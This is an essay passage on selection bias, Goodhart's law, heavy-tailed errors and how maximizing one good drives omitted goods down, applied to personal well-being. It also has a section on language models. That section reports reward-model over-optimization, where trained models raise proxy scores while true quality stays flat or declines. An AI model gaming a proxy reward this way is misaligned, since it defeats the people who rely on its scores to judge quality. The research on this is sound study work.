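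Michel Nivard replied that early and adult performance are positively related in the population, and that the reversal among the elite is "the mechanical consequence of selection" (quoted by the Danish blog Punditokraterne in *Selektions bias*, 2025). *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and with data that follow chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone can produce such reversals, and can also make a weak benefit look the same as a weak harm.

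The 90% figure is also consistent with a strong correlation between early and adult performance. If the correlation were 0.8, about 90% of the people who ranked in the top 1 in 10,000 at either stage would do so at only one. So neither finding is good evidence that early success holds people back. Intense early training might still be harmful, but comparing only people who reached the top is a poor way to test that.

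Looking only at cases near a frontier can also hide a real trade-off. *A minimal scenario for the origin of non-equilibrium order* (2024) considers mutations of a molecule or organism that is already close to the best available combination of two traits. Most mutations move it back towards ordinary variants, and only rare ones move it along the frontier. A biologist who tests only a couple of typical mutations can therefore conclude that the two traits improve together, when there is actually a trade-off between them. Similarly, if Fay falls ill and loses both pleasure and friends, that doesn't show that she could have had more of both.

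### Which countries are happiest?

Scott Alexander's *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life* (2018) applies Lewis's idea to happiness research. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Latin American countries rank highest on positive emotion, and African countries on how meaningful people find their lives. By Gwern's simulations, if scores are normally distributed across 150 countries, two of these measures would need a correlation of about 0.92 to have a 50% chance of the same country ranking first on both. We should therefore expect different countries to rank first on different measures, even if pleasant feeling, life satisfaction and meaning are closely related.

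Alexander concludes that we learn the word "happiness" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain, where all the measures give the same result. Two people can learn the word from the same cases and still weight the measures differently. They will agree that Finland and Costa Rica are both happier than North Korea but disagree about which of the two is happier, though neither is mistaken about the facts.

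Alexander then turns to moral theories, which also mostly agree about ordinary cases and diverge in extreme ones. Here he begins to doubt the metaphor. People with a very strong grip still have fairly strong arms, but a universe converted into euphoric nervous tissue, which might be ideal for someone who cares only about pleasure, is abominable from a religious point of view. I think this doubt is justified, because imperfect correlation alone can't explain a drop that steep.

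Some readers object that this is only regression to the mean, the tendency of people with an extreme score on one measure to have a less extreme score on another. Mathematically they are largely right, since *ρa* is closer to average than *a* is, and Lewis makes the connection too. But the conclusion that different measures have different winners follows either way. Alexander's point about the meaning of "happiness" also goes beyond the statistics, because no formula can determine which measure to use when they disagree.

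The connection is a reason not to invent causes. *The Regression Effect*, a Duke University lecture note, explains why people with very high test scores tend to do worse on a retest. More people are near the average than far above it, so a very high score is more likely to come from someone slightly less able who had good luck than from someone even more able who had bad luck. The luck usually doesn't repeat. The *regression fallacy* is concluding that something else must have made the scores fall.

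Joan could make this mistake about her own life. Suppose she begins to maximize pleasure after an unusually sociable month. Her friendships will probably look worse the next month whatever she does, and she may blame the new policy. A drop from a peak is especially weak evidence that the policy did harm, because a good that fluctuates is below its highest level nearly all the time.

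## When pushing a score higher stops helping another good, and when it harms it

If pleasure and friendship follow the bell curve and are positively correlated, choosing ever more pleasant lives keeps raising expected friendship. With other distributions, expected friendship can level off, fall back to average or drop below it. Research on *Goodhart's law* explains when each of these happens. The law originated with the economist Charles Goodhart, but its best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

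El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, turn this into a simple model. Suppose a university wants to hire good scientists but can't observe how good they are, so it goes by citations. The quality it wants is the *goal*, *G*, and the citation score is the *measure*, *M*. The *discrepancy*, *ξ*, is everything else that affects citations, such as luck and fashionable topics:

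$$M = G + \xi.$$

To optimize the measure, the university keeps only the candidates who score at least *m*, and then raises *m*. We want to know how this affects *E*[*G* | *M* ≥ *m*], the average quality of the candidates who remain. The candidates themselves don't change, so this models choosing among existing lives, not changing one.

### Light and heavy tails

Whether pushing a score higher stops helping another good or harms it depends mostly on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows, and a *light tail* otherwise. Height has a light tail and wealth has a heavy one.

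*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses wealth and height to show the difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed quantities. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is probably because one of them is extreme. If two strangers have ten billion dollars between them, one is probably a billionaire and the other is probably not rich. Height is light-tailed, so two strangers whose heights add up to 13 feet are probably both about six and a half feet tall.

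The same reasoning applies to a measure. If its discrepancy from the goal has a much heavier tail than the goal itself, an extremely high score is probably due to the discrepancy alone and is almost no evidence of how well the goal was met.

### Three kinds of discrepancy

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work through several distributions, assuming at first that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. This table shows the expected goal among the remaining cases if the goal and the measure correlate at 0.9 in the whole group. In the exponential and power-law columns, the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the normal column, the figures are standard deviations above average.

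| Cases kept | Exponential discrepancy | Normal goal and discrepancy | Power-law discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.86 | 1.6 | 0.90 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.86 | 3.0 | 0.63 |
| Top one in a million | 0.86 | 4.5 | 0.51 |

With an exponential discrepancy, the goal rises and then levels off as the threshold increases. Each extra point of discrepancy is rarer than the last by the same factor. Once the threshold is above 1, nobody can pass without a positive discrepancy. Raising the threshold further then cuts every candidate's chance of passing by the same proportion, so the mix of good and bad candidates among those who pass stays the same.

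When the goal and the measure are normally distributed, the goal keeps rising as we select for higher scores, but the measure becomes less useful for comparing the cases that remain. Its correlation with the goal is 0.9 in the whole group, about 0.54 in the top 1% and about 0.36 in the top one in a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation eventually reaches zero, but extremely slowly.

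A power-law discrepancy has a heavy tail, and the goal rises, falls sharply and ends up back at its average. (The table uses a probability density proportional to *x*<sup>−3.5</sup>.) The correlation between goal and measure among the top cases also becomes negative, because a power-law discrepancy that passes a threshold tends to exceed it by an amount proportional to the threshold. Here, a discrepancy of at least *x* should exceed *x* by about *x*/1.5 on average. Suppose a candidate must score at least 10 to pass. A candidate with a goal of 1 needs a discrepancy of at least 9, so if she passes, we should expect her to overshoot by 6 and score 16. A candidate with a goal of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10, so if she passes, we should expect her to overshoot by about 6.7 and score 16.7. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore have higher scores on average.

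El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective we can safely be when the discrepancy is heavy-tailed. If the correlation in the whole group is *ρ*, they suggest keeping no smaller a fraction than

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}.$$

At a correlation of 0.9 this means stopping near the top 49%, and at 0.99 near the top 14%. Safely choosing the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

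These limits seem too cautious for the example in the table, where the expected goal peaks at around the top 10%, not the top 49%. They also don't apply to normal variables, for which selecting harder always raises the expected goal. If the goal also has a heavy tail, and it is heavier than the discrepancy's, the measure becomes an excellent guide to the goal at the extremes. If the discrepancy's tail is the heavier of the two, harm can begin at a much stricter cutoff. In one such example, with a correlation very close to 1, it began only at around the top one in four million.

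### When the discrepancy depends on the goal

If the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is independent of the goal, people who score higher on the goal are at least as likely to pass a threshold on the measure. So even with the heaviest tails, the people who pass do at least as well on the goal, on average, as people chosen at random.

This is no longer true if the discrepancy depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, so the measure looks equally accurate for good and bad candidates. But the discrepancy's tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. The highest scores therefore come from the worst candidates, and the expected goal among candidates who score above a threshold falls without limit as the threshold rises.

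They also simulate a more realistic case, in which a recommendation system shows someone content that gradually shifts her tastes. The designers test 100,000 versions of the system, but their test underestimates how strongly the content affects her. Across all versions, the test result and the true goal have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test result scores only 986 on the true goal, while the highest score of any version is 56,539.

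Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence more systematically. If the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, then at high thresholds

$$E[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

The denominator is the variance of the measure, and *a* + *c* is the covariance of the measure with the goal. So if the two are positively correlated before selection, selecting harder on the measure keeps raising the goal, whatever the dependence.

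Heavy tails make dependence much more dangerous. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other example, the goal can't go below 0, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected goal then approaches (*η*/*m*)<sup>*b*−1</sup>, where *η* is the smallest possible discrepancy and *b* now stands for how quickly the discrepancy's tail thins out. Doubling the threshold *m* cuts the expected goal to a quarter if *b* is 3, and to an eighth if *b* is 4. Surprisingly, a lighter tail is worse here, because a discrepancy of a given size then requires an even lower goal.

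The two papers define "strong" Goodhart's law differently. In the 2024 paper, Goodhart's law is weak when further optimization doesn't help the goal and strong when it harms the goal, which shows up as a negative correlation among the top cases. In the 2025 paper, it is strong only if the goal falls to its minimum.

| What happens to the goal | Label in the 2024 paper | Label in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
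| It keeps rising, while its correlation with the measure fades | Very weak | Benign |
| It levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| It rises, then falls back to its average | Strong | Weak |
| It falls to its minimum, or without limit if it has none | Infinite, if it has no minimum | Strong |

Most of the confusion comes from the case in the third row, where the goal has fallen far from its peak but not below its starting level. People can fairly call the optimization past the peak harmful and the process as a whole merely useless.

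### Two welfare goods with a shared cause

None of these authors write about well-being, but we can adapt their model to two welfare goods. (The adaptation is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.) Let *A* be pleasure and *B* friendship, and suppose that

$$A = S + P, \qquad B = S + Q.$$

*S* is whatever raises both goods, such as a cheerful temperament. *P* raises only pleasure, and *Q* raises only friendship. If all three are independent, choosing people for their pleasure is like hiring scientists for their citations, with *S* as the goal and *P* as the discrepancy. *Q* has no effect on who passes, so it stays at its average:

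$$E[B \mid A \ge a] = E[S \mid A \ge a] + E[Q].$$

If all three are normal, so are pleasure and friendship, and expected friendship again rises for as long as pleasure does.

*P* could also have a heavy tail, perhaps because a few people have a quirk of brain chemistry that gives them enormous pleasure. If *S* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Q* averages zero and *P* follows the same power law as before, expected friendship rises from 0.50 to 0.90 and then falls back almost to 0.50, as in the last column of the first table. It falls because we are selecting different people, not because anyone loses friends. By the end, the people we select get almost all their pleasure from the quirk and are ordinary in everything that affects friendship. Selecting for still more pleasure then leaves expected friendship unchanged, which is decoupling.

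Friendship ends up below average only if large values of *P* go with low values of *B*. Suppose the most intense pleasures come from a drug whose users have 0.3 points less *Q* than other people. Choosing for extreme pleasure then selects the drug's users, and expected friendship falls towards 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Pleasure and friendship could still be positively correlated in the town as a whole, because very few people use the drug. This couldn't happen if pleasure and friendship were jointly normal, since the relation between them would then have the same sign at every level. So if *P* might have a heavy tail, a survey of ordinary people is weak evidence about extreme pleasure. We also need to know where the extreme pleasure comes from, and whether its source makes people lose friends, for example by taking up their time or money.

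### Over-optimization in language models

The best measurements of these effects come from language models. Developers often train a model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a second model trained on people's preferences to rate replies. The score is a measure of the goal, which is the quality people want. *Over-optimization* occurs when the score keeps rising but quality falls.

To prevent it, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The standard penalty uses KL divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different replies have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty may not work if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail.

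Suppose some replies get a mistaken score of a million, and the trained model gives one of them once in every 100,000 replies. This raises its average score by 10, although nearly all its replies are the same as before. If the original model's chance of giving a reply with such a high score falls with the cube of the score, the trained model's divergence from it is only about 0.0003. If the scores have a normal tail, the original chance is so small that the same change has a divergence of about 5 million. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can therefore reach any average score for almost no penalty and be no better than it was before training. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although quality doesn't fall below its starting level.

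They also show that this doesn't depend on the penalty. Suppose we keep only the replies with the highest scores, and the errors are independent of quality. Quality returns to its average if the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does. It rises without limit if the errors' tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit.

To see which case is more realistic, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text, and one of them on 16,000 strings written by a version of Llama. The scores looked light-tailed, except for an ambiguous result from one model on the random strings. This suggests the errors are light-tailed too, though they could be heavy-tailed on text outside the tests.

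Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause over-optimization, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already observed it in 2023. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes one way this could happen. Strong optimization pushes a model towards kinds of replies that were rare in the reward model's training data. Such replies are harder to score, and many are probably also bad.

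Some recent experiments have found that raising one score can leave another unchanged. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model was trained on legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers. This reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero. The correlation between the two was also close to zero, so the model got better at the surface features without getting better or worse at law.

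Other studies have found a decline. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) had small language models answer maths and multiple-choice questions up to 1,024 times each, and used reward models to pick the highest-scoring answer. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy typically rose at first and then fell, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. This is especially good evidence because the researchers could check whether each answer was correct without using another model to judge it.

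Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar pattern in story writing. They trained Qwen3 models to write stories using verdicts from judge models, then rated the stories with a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. When the training judges gave only a verdict, the writing models' Elo ratings (the system used in chess) fell by an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training. When the judges reasoned first, the ratings fell by an average of 130 points, although these judges had agreed more often with the larger judge on a fixed set of stories. One model fell from 803 to 501, a gap at which its peak version should win about 85% of comparisons with its final version.

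More capable writers also seemed to reach the turning point sooner. With judges that reasoned first, the largest writer peaked at around step 130 and the next largest at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their peaks at the end, around step 460. No people rated the stories, so some of the decline could reflect the larger judge's own quirks. That judge's ratings were supposed to represent true quality, but they also left out variety. In one set-up, 94% of the stories from a writer's highest-rated stage opened with the same line.

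These declines don't seem to require heavy tails. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 replies. The highest true reward they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The largest of a set of normal draws grows in much the same way as the number of draws increases, so the result is consistent with light tails, at least until true reward peaks.

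But making the tail heavier seems to make over-optimization worse. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power, keeping their signs. This leaves the ranking of replies unchanged but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With the usual KL penalty, scores from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed during training. With a different penalty, which applies to large increases in the probability of any reply, they mostly rose and levelled off.

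The experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the tails, because raising scores to the 8th power also removes most of the difference between middling replies. A score of 2 becomes 256, but a score of 0.5 becomes about 0.004. The model may therefore have had little to learn from besides the extremes.

In most of these experiments, the reported decline is from a peak, so quality may still have ended above where it started. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that it can fall below its starting level. In their model, an agent pursuing an imprecise objective improves on the present situation if its abilities are limited enough, but makes things worse than they are now if it is capable enough. They call this "Goldilocks' law".

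## How a shared budget drives omitted goods to their minimum

Changing a life can make someone lose friends, which choosing among existing lives cannot do. If Joan uses the hours she spends with friends for something else, her friendships may get worse.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model describes this kind of maximizing. It consists only of some goods, a budget and a target, so we can apply it to a life as well as a machine.

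### The model and its first theorem

A state of the world *s* is a list of levels, *s*₁ to *s*<sub>L</sub>, one for each good. The level of each good *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. A cost function *C* measures how far the state exceeds the available resources, so a state is feasible if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Raising the level of any good increases both the cost *C*(*s*) and the overall value *U*(*s*).

The target increases with some of the goods and does not depend on the rest. The maximizer moves through states within the budget until the target is as high as possible. The model includes no assumptions about the route or how long it takes.

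If this process settles at a final state, every omitted good is at its lower bound there. This is the first theorem, stated in the introduction. Suppose Joan has settled at what she thinks is the most pleasant life her resources allow, and her friendships are still above their lower bound. Friendship takes resources, so if she let her friendships slip a little, she could spend the freed resources on pleasure. The new life would be within her budget and more pleasant, so the life she settled at wasn't the most pleasant one available.

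This argument works however small the gain in pleasure is. If Joan can't get one more pleasant minute by giving up less, she will give up a whole friendship for it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), where he warned that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under the theorem, the extreme for omitted goods is their minimum, because every good uses up resources.

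### An example with four goods

The paper's own example is a system that recommends content to the users of a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The overall value is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the levels must satisfy

$$s_A^2 + s_B^2 + s_C^2 + s_D^2 \le 100.$$

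Let the lowest possible level of each good be 0. The best state within the budget has all four goods at 5, for a total of 20. Raising one of them from 5 to 6 would use 11 more units of the budget, while lowering another from 5 to 4 would free only 9.

Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality is harder, and community well-being is very hard. Suppose the designers therefore tell the system to maximize the sum of revenue and engagement quality. It ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two goods, for a total of about 14.1. The total would have been about 17.3 if they had left out only one good, and 10 if three.

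The next table shows one possible route to the final state. It starts with a ranking that is good for diversity and the community but scores low on the target (the starting figures are invented). The last column shows how much of the omitted goods the system gives up for each further point of the target.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and community, each | Overall total | Omitted points lost per target point gained |
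|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 18.8 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1 |
| 6.36 | 3.08 | 18.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 | 7 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | No limit |

The omitted goods decline throughout, but at first the designers gain more than they lose. After the third row, every further gain in the target lowers the total. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their own simulation, and the total ended below its starting level whichever pair of goods they put in the target.

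### How diminishing returns make the trades harmful

The first theorem leaves open whether the final state is bad. A second theorem gives the conditions under which maximizing *any* incomplete target eventually makes the overall value arbitrarily low.

The main condition is *compactness*. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, the set of states that satisfy the cost limit and are worth at least *u* must be closed and bounded for every level of value *u*. Roughly, if you keep changing the world in one direction, you must eventually exceed the cost limit or reach a state worth less than *u*.

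According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete target and every level *u*, maximizing the target eventually brings the overall value down to *u* or lower whenever an omitted good's lower bound is low enough. Low enough means below some level *B*, which can depend on the target, the omitted good and *u*.

The example of happiness and beauty from the introduction meets the condition. Beauty couldn't go below 0, and maximizing happiness ended with a total of about 4.25. If beauty could go down to −5, the total would end at about −0.7, and if it could go down to −10, at about −5.7. Lowering beauty from 0 to −10 raises happiness by less than a tenth of a point, but the maximizer does it anyway.

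So the harm depends on how low the omitted good can go, and Neth objects that real lower bounds may not be low enough.

Neth also gives a simple case in which compactness fails. Suppose the budget is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the overall value is *x* + 2*y*, and the target is *y*. Each added point of *y* takes away one point of *x* but is worth twice as much, however much *y* there already is. Maximizing *y* still drives *x* to its lower bound, as the first theorem implies, but each step increases overall value.

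What this case lacks is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of a good as

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is roughly the value gained by spending one more unit of the budget on it. Sensitivity can fall as a good increases because each further point is worth less, as when a tenth friend adds less to Joan's life than the first did. It can also fall because each further point costs more. They prove that compactness holds if three things are true:

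- The sensitivity of every good never rises as the good increases, and eventually approaches zero.
- The overall value and the cost are both sums of separate contributions from each good.
- The cost of a further point of any good never drops below some positive minimum.

In the website example, the sensitivity of a good at level *s* is 1/(2*s*). In the first row of the table, a unit of the budget raises revenue seven times as much as it would raise diversity. By the row where revenue is at 7, the ratio has reversed, and a unit would raise diversity seven times as much as revenue. The system still shifts budget to revenue because its target includes only the gains in revenue.

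The second of the three conditions is a strong assumption about well-being, and it fails if Parfit's suggestion about wholes and parts is right. Compactness could still hold for other reasons, and the first theorem doesn't depend on this condition.

### A target that includes every good

The first theorem doesn't apply to a target that includes every good, but such a target can still have the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues study how much harm the wrong weights can do. Suppose the overall value is 2*a* + *b*, the target is *a* + 2*b*, and the budget is *a* + *b* ≤ 10. The target is highest when *b* is 10 and *a* is 0. The overall value is then 10, when it could have been 20.

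Wrong weights do less harm when the frontier is curved. If the website's designers included all four goods but gave revenue and engagement twice their proper weight, the system would end with about 6.3 of each, and about 3.2 each of diversity and community. The total would be about 19, which is close to the best possible. With ten times the proper weight, diversity and community would end at about 0.7 each and the total at about 15.5, so giving a good very little weight is nearly as bad as omitting it.

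For any bounded set of affordable states, Cross and colleagues prove that every point on the frontier is optimal for some target that includes every good. In their example, a restaurant's AI manager cares about the number of meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. With some weights on these two goods, it buys the cheapest ingredients, serves as many meals as possible and leaves satisfaction at its minimum. The proof shows that such targets exist, but not how likely anyone is to choose one.

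### Workers whose employer measures only one task

Economists had reached a similar result much earlier by studying pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with a dispute over whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

In the model, a worker divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. How tiring the work is depends only on the total attention the worker gives. The worker is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, without a bonus.

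Suppose a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful. If the homeowner pays a bonus for punctuality, an hour spent on punctuality earns money, while an equally tiring hour spent on care earns nothing. The builder therefore spends every hour on punctuality, however small the bonus is. The reasoning is the same as in the first theorem, except that the budget of attention isn't fixed, because a bonus can also make the builder work longer, with all the extra hours going to punctuality.

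Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract has no bonus if the job is worthless without care. With a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided, so is willing to divide them as the homeowner prefers.

The result is less extreme if the two tasks are only partial substitutes, so that effort on one makes effort on the other somewhat more tiring. A bonus for the measured task then reduces effort on the unmeasured one, but not necessarily to zero. (If effort on one task makes the other *easier*, the bonus can increase both.)

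*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) tested the prediction on 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. Managers counted how much each worker produced, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and didn't record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked everything. After a baseline period, each worker had one round with a bonus for high output and one round with only an encouraging letter, in random order. The bonus was about 40% of normal pay.

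Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. The 72.4% estimate compares each worker with herself on a logarithmic scale, and the difference in plain averages is smaller. Workers made 0.9% of possible mistakes in the baseline period, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus.

This supports the prediction that quality falls, but quality stayed far above its lower bound. Output rose so much more than defects that the factories also made more good products. Each bonus round lasted only six to eight hours, so we can't tell from the experiment whether quality would have kept falling over a year.

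The effect also depended on how the factories normally paid people. Among workers on a flat hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. Among workers who already earned a piece rate, output rose by only 3.7% and defects didn't increase significantly. In the published version of the study, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) again find a significant loss of quality only among the flat-wage workers. One plausible explanation is that the piece-rate workers were already working so fast that the bonus didn't change much.

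The letter raised output by about 9% over the baseline, and in the worker-by-worker comparison it didn't increase the defect rate. So the workers had enough slack to produce more without lowering quality. The bonus gave them a reason to produce even more by taking effort away from quality.

Earlier studies had found mixed and mostly small effects. In experiments in Kenya and India, for instance, paying teachers for results improved the outcomes that determined their pay without harming the others. Hong and colleagues think this is probably because people in most of these studies knew someone could see the work they weren't being paid for. They cite an experiment in which a journal paid its referees to report on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, didn't get worse. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly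 shorter.

### Do these assumptions hold for a human life?

The conclusion that Joan's friendships will fall to their minimum depends on three assumptions, which are much more likely to hold for a simple machine than for a nurse.

The first assumption is that cutting any omitted good, even slightly, frees resources that can raise the target. This is often true of friendship, because seeing people takes up evenings. But in the introduction's example of Joan's ten free hours, her pleasure was highest when she spent five of them with friends. Cutting this to four would free an hour, but she would have nothing more enjoyable to do with it. The assumption fails whenever one good helps to produce another or reduces the resources another requires. It also fails for goods that take no resources to keep, such as knowing how to read.

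The second assumption is that the maximizer controls all the goods. Joan can stop ringing her friends, but she can't stop them from ringing her, and she can't decide to forget what she knows. If she has already exhibited her paintings, she can't undo that achievement. Such goods may stop improving when she maximizes pleasure, but she can't convert them into pleasure. She does have a lot of control over her free time, so the goods that depend on it are more at risk.

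I think the third assumption, that the maximizing continues to the end, is the most doubtful. People get bored, fall ill, change their minds or settle for good enough. The theorem describes only the final state, and Neth points out that it doesn't show how quickly anyone reaches it.

Stopping slightly short of the highest possible target can make a big difference to the omitted goods. On the route in the table, a system that stops at 90% of that target still has about 3.1 of each omitted good and an overall total of 18.9. At 99%, it has about 1 of each and a total of 16. Gaining the last 1% eliminates the remaining diversity and community well-being. If Joan's frontier curves the same way, she could have a very pleasant life, though not the most pleasant one possible, without losing most of her friendships.

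### Protecting the omitted goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted goods fixed, so that any gain in the target is also a gain overall. If the website starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 5 each of diversity and community, it is using only 52 of its 100 units. The system can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without touching the others, which raises the total from 12 to 20. But if diversity and community start at 7 each, the website has already used the whole budget and the system can't improve anything. It is also hard to hold a good fixed if nobody has thought of it, and that may be why it was left out of the target.

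Joan could do something similar by keeping two evenings a week for her friends and choosing by pleasure on the others.

The other remedy is to revise the target as circumstances change. At each step, the designers include the goods with the highest sensitivities, run the system briefly, and check again. In the table, revenue and engagement are the right goods to include at first, but the designers should stop once all four goods reach 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each short step improves things overall if the system is *efficient*, meaning roughly that it doesn't sacrifice more of an omitted good than it must to improve the target. This guarantee doesn't cover a system that might destroy a lot of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue, and the safest choice is to switch such a system off immediately.

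Combining the remedies works even better. At each step, the designers include only the most and the least sensitive goods and hold the rest fixed. If the website starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, the first step turns a 1 and a 7 into two 5s, and the second does the same with the other pair. The total rises from 16 to 18 to 20, the best possible.

For this to work, someone has to keep judging correctly how much each good is worth, and the system mustn't interfere with the revisions. Joan would have to do the judging herself. If a year of easy pleasures has made her care less about her friends, she may put too little weight on friendship when she next revises her target.

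## How far down the omitted goods go and whether life gets worse

Joan could lose every friend and still end up with a better life if the pleasure she gained was worth more than the friendships. So a person doesn't necessarily end up worse off, even if the omitted goods fall to their lower bound.

In Neth's example with a budget of *x* + *y* ≤ 5, maximizing one good can make a life better or worse. If neither good can fall below 0, someone who starts with 3 of *x* and 2 of *y* and maximizes *y* ends with 0 of *x* and 5 of *y*. If her life is worth *x* + 2*y*, as before, its value rises from 7 to 10. But if only *x* has value, and she pursued *y* because the two had usually gone together, the same outcome makes her life as bad as it can be.

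### Losses compared with the best life and with the present one

Most cases are somewhere in between, like the example of happiness and beauty, where the limit was 2<sup>*x*</sup> + 2<sup>*y*</sup> ≤ 20. The best state within this limit has equal amounts of both, because each further point of a good uses up more of the limit than the last. Each is then log₂ 10, or about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64.

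Neth measures the damage in two ways. If *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*\* is the state where the target is highest, and *U* is overall value, then

$$\text{ideal loss} = \max_s U(s) - U(s^*), \qquad \text{actual loss} = U(s_0) - U(s^*).$$

| Happiness and beauty at the start | Starting total | Final total | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |

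The ideal loss is 2.40 for both people, because it compares the final state with the best one they could have reached. If they would lose less than 2.40 by working out everything that matters and then pursuing it, they should do that instead of maximizing happiness.

The actual loss is how much worse off someone ends up than if things had been left alone. It is negative for the person who started with 2 of each, so she gained, though she could have gained much more.

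### When maximizing has to do harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm was compactness. Neth thinks it is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

It is too weak because it holds in this example, and yet one of the two people gains.

It is too strong because it rules out any scale of value that has a minimum. Suppose we replace each total *T* with

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-T}},$$

which is always between 0 and 1. The best state now scores 0.9987, the start at 3 and 3 scores 0.9975, the final state 0.9859, and the start at 2 and 2 scores 0.9820. The order hasn't changed, so maximizing happiness still harms one person and benefits the other. But compactness now fails. Ignoring lower bounds, every affordable state is worth more than 0, even one with beauty at minus a million, so the states worth at least 0 no longer form a bounded set. Whether maximizing happiness harms someone shouldn't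 depend on which of these scales we use.

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest overall value, at least one omitted good is above its lower bound. If maximizing the target takes all the omitted goods to their lower bounds, as it does under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem, the final state can't be one of the best, so the ideal loss is positive. Minimal Balance holds for both people in the example, because the best state contains 3.32 of beauty.

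*Actual Balance* holds when some omitted good is now above its lower bound and every attainable state with that good at its lower bound is worse than the present state. This guarantees a positive actual loss. In the example, nobody can get a total above 4.25 without beauty, so Actual Balance holds for the person who starts at 6 but not for the one who starts at 4.

These conditions require much less measurement than compactness does. We only need to know which states are best for Minimal Balance, and how states rank against the present one for Actual Balance. Joan has to decide whether her present life is better than any friendless life she could have, but not how many points a friendship is worth.

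Neth defends Minimal Balance by comparing the goods to people bargaining over fixed resources, where a reasonable settlement wouldn't leave anyone with nothing. The comparison is fairly weak, because goods, unlike people, can't have a claim to a share. When a life was worth *x* + 2*y*, for example, the best one contained no *x*. Neth defends Actual Balance by arguing that the world is probably somewhat well-rounded already, often for reasons we don't know, so we should be wary of radical changes when we can't measure everything that matters.

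Actual Balance also assumes much of what we want to find out. Once we accept that Joan will end up friendless, it almost directly implies that she will be worse off. A hedonist would reject it if a friendless life could be more pleasant than her present one. It is still useful because it turns a vague worry about maximizing into a specific question about which lives are better.

### Stopping before the end

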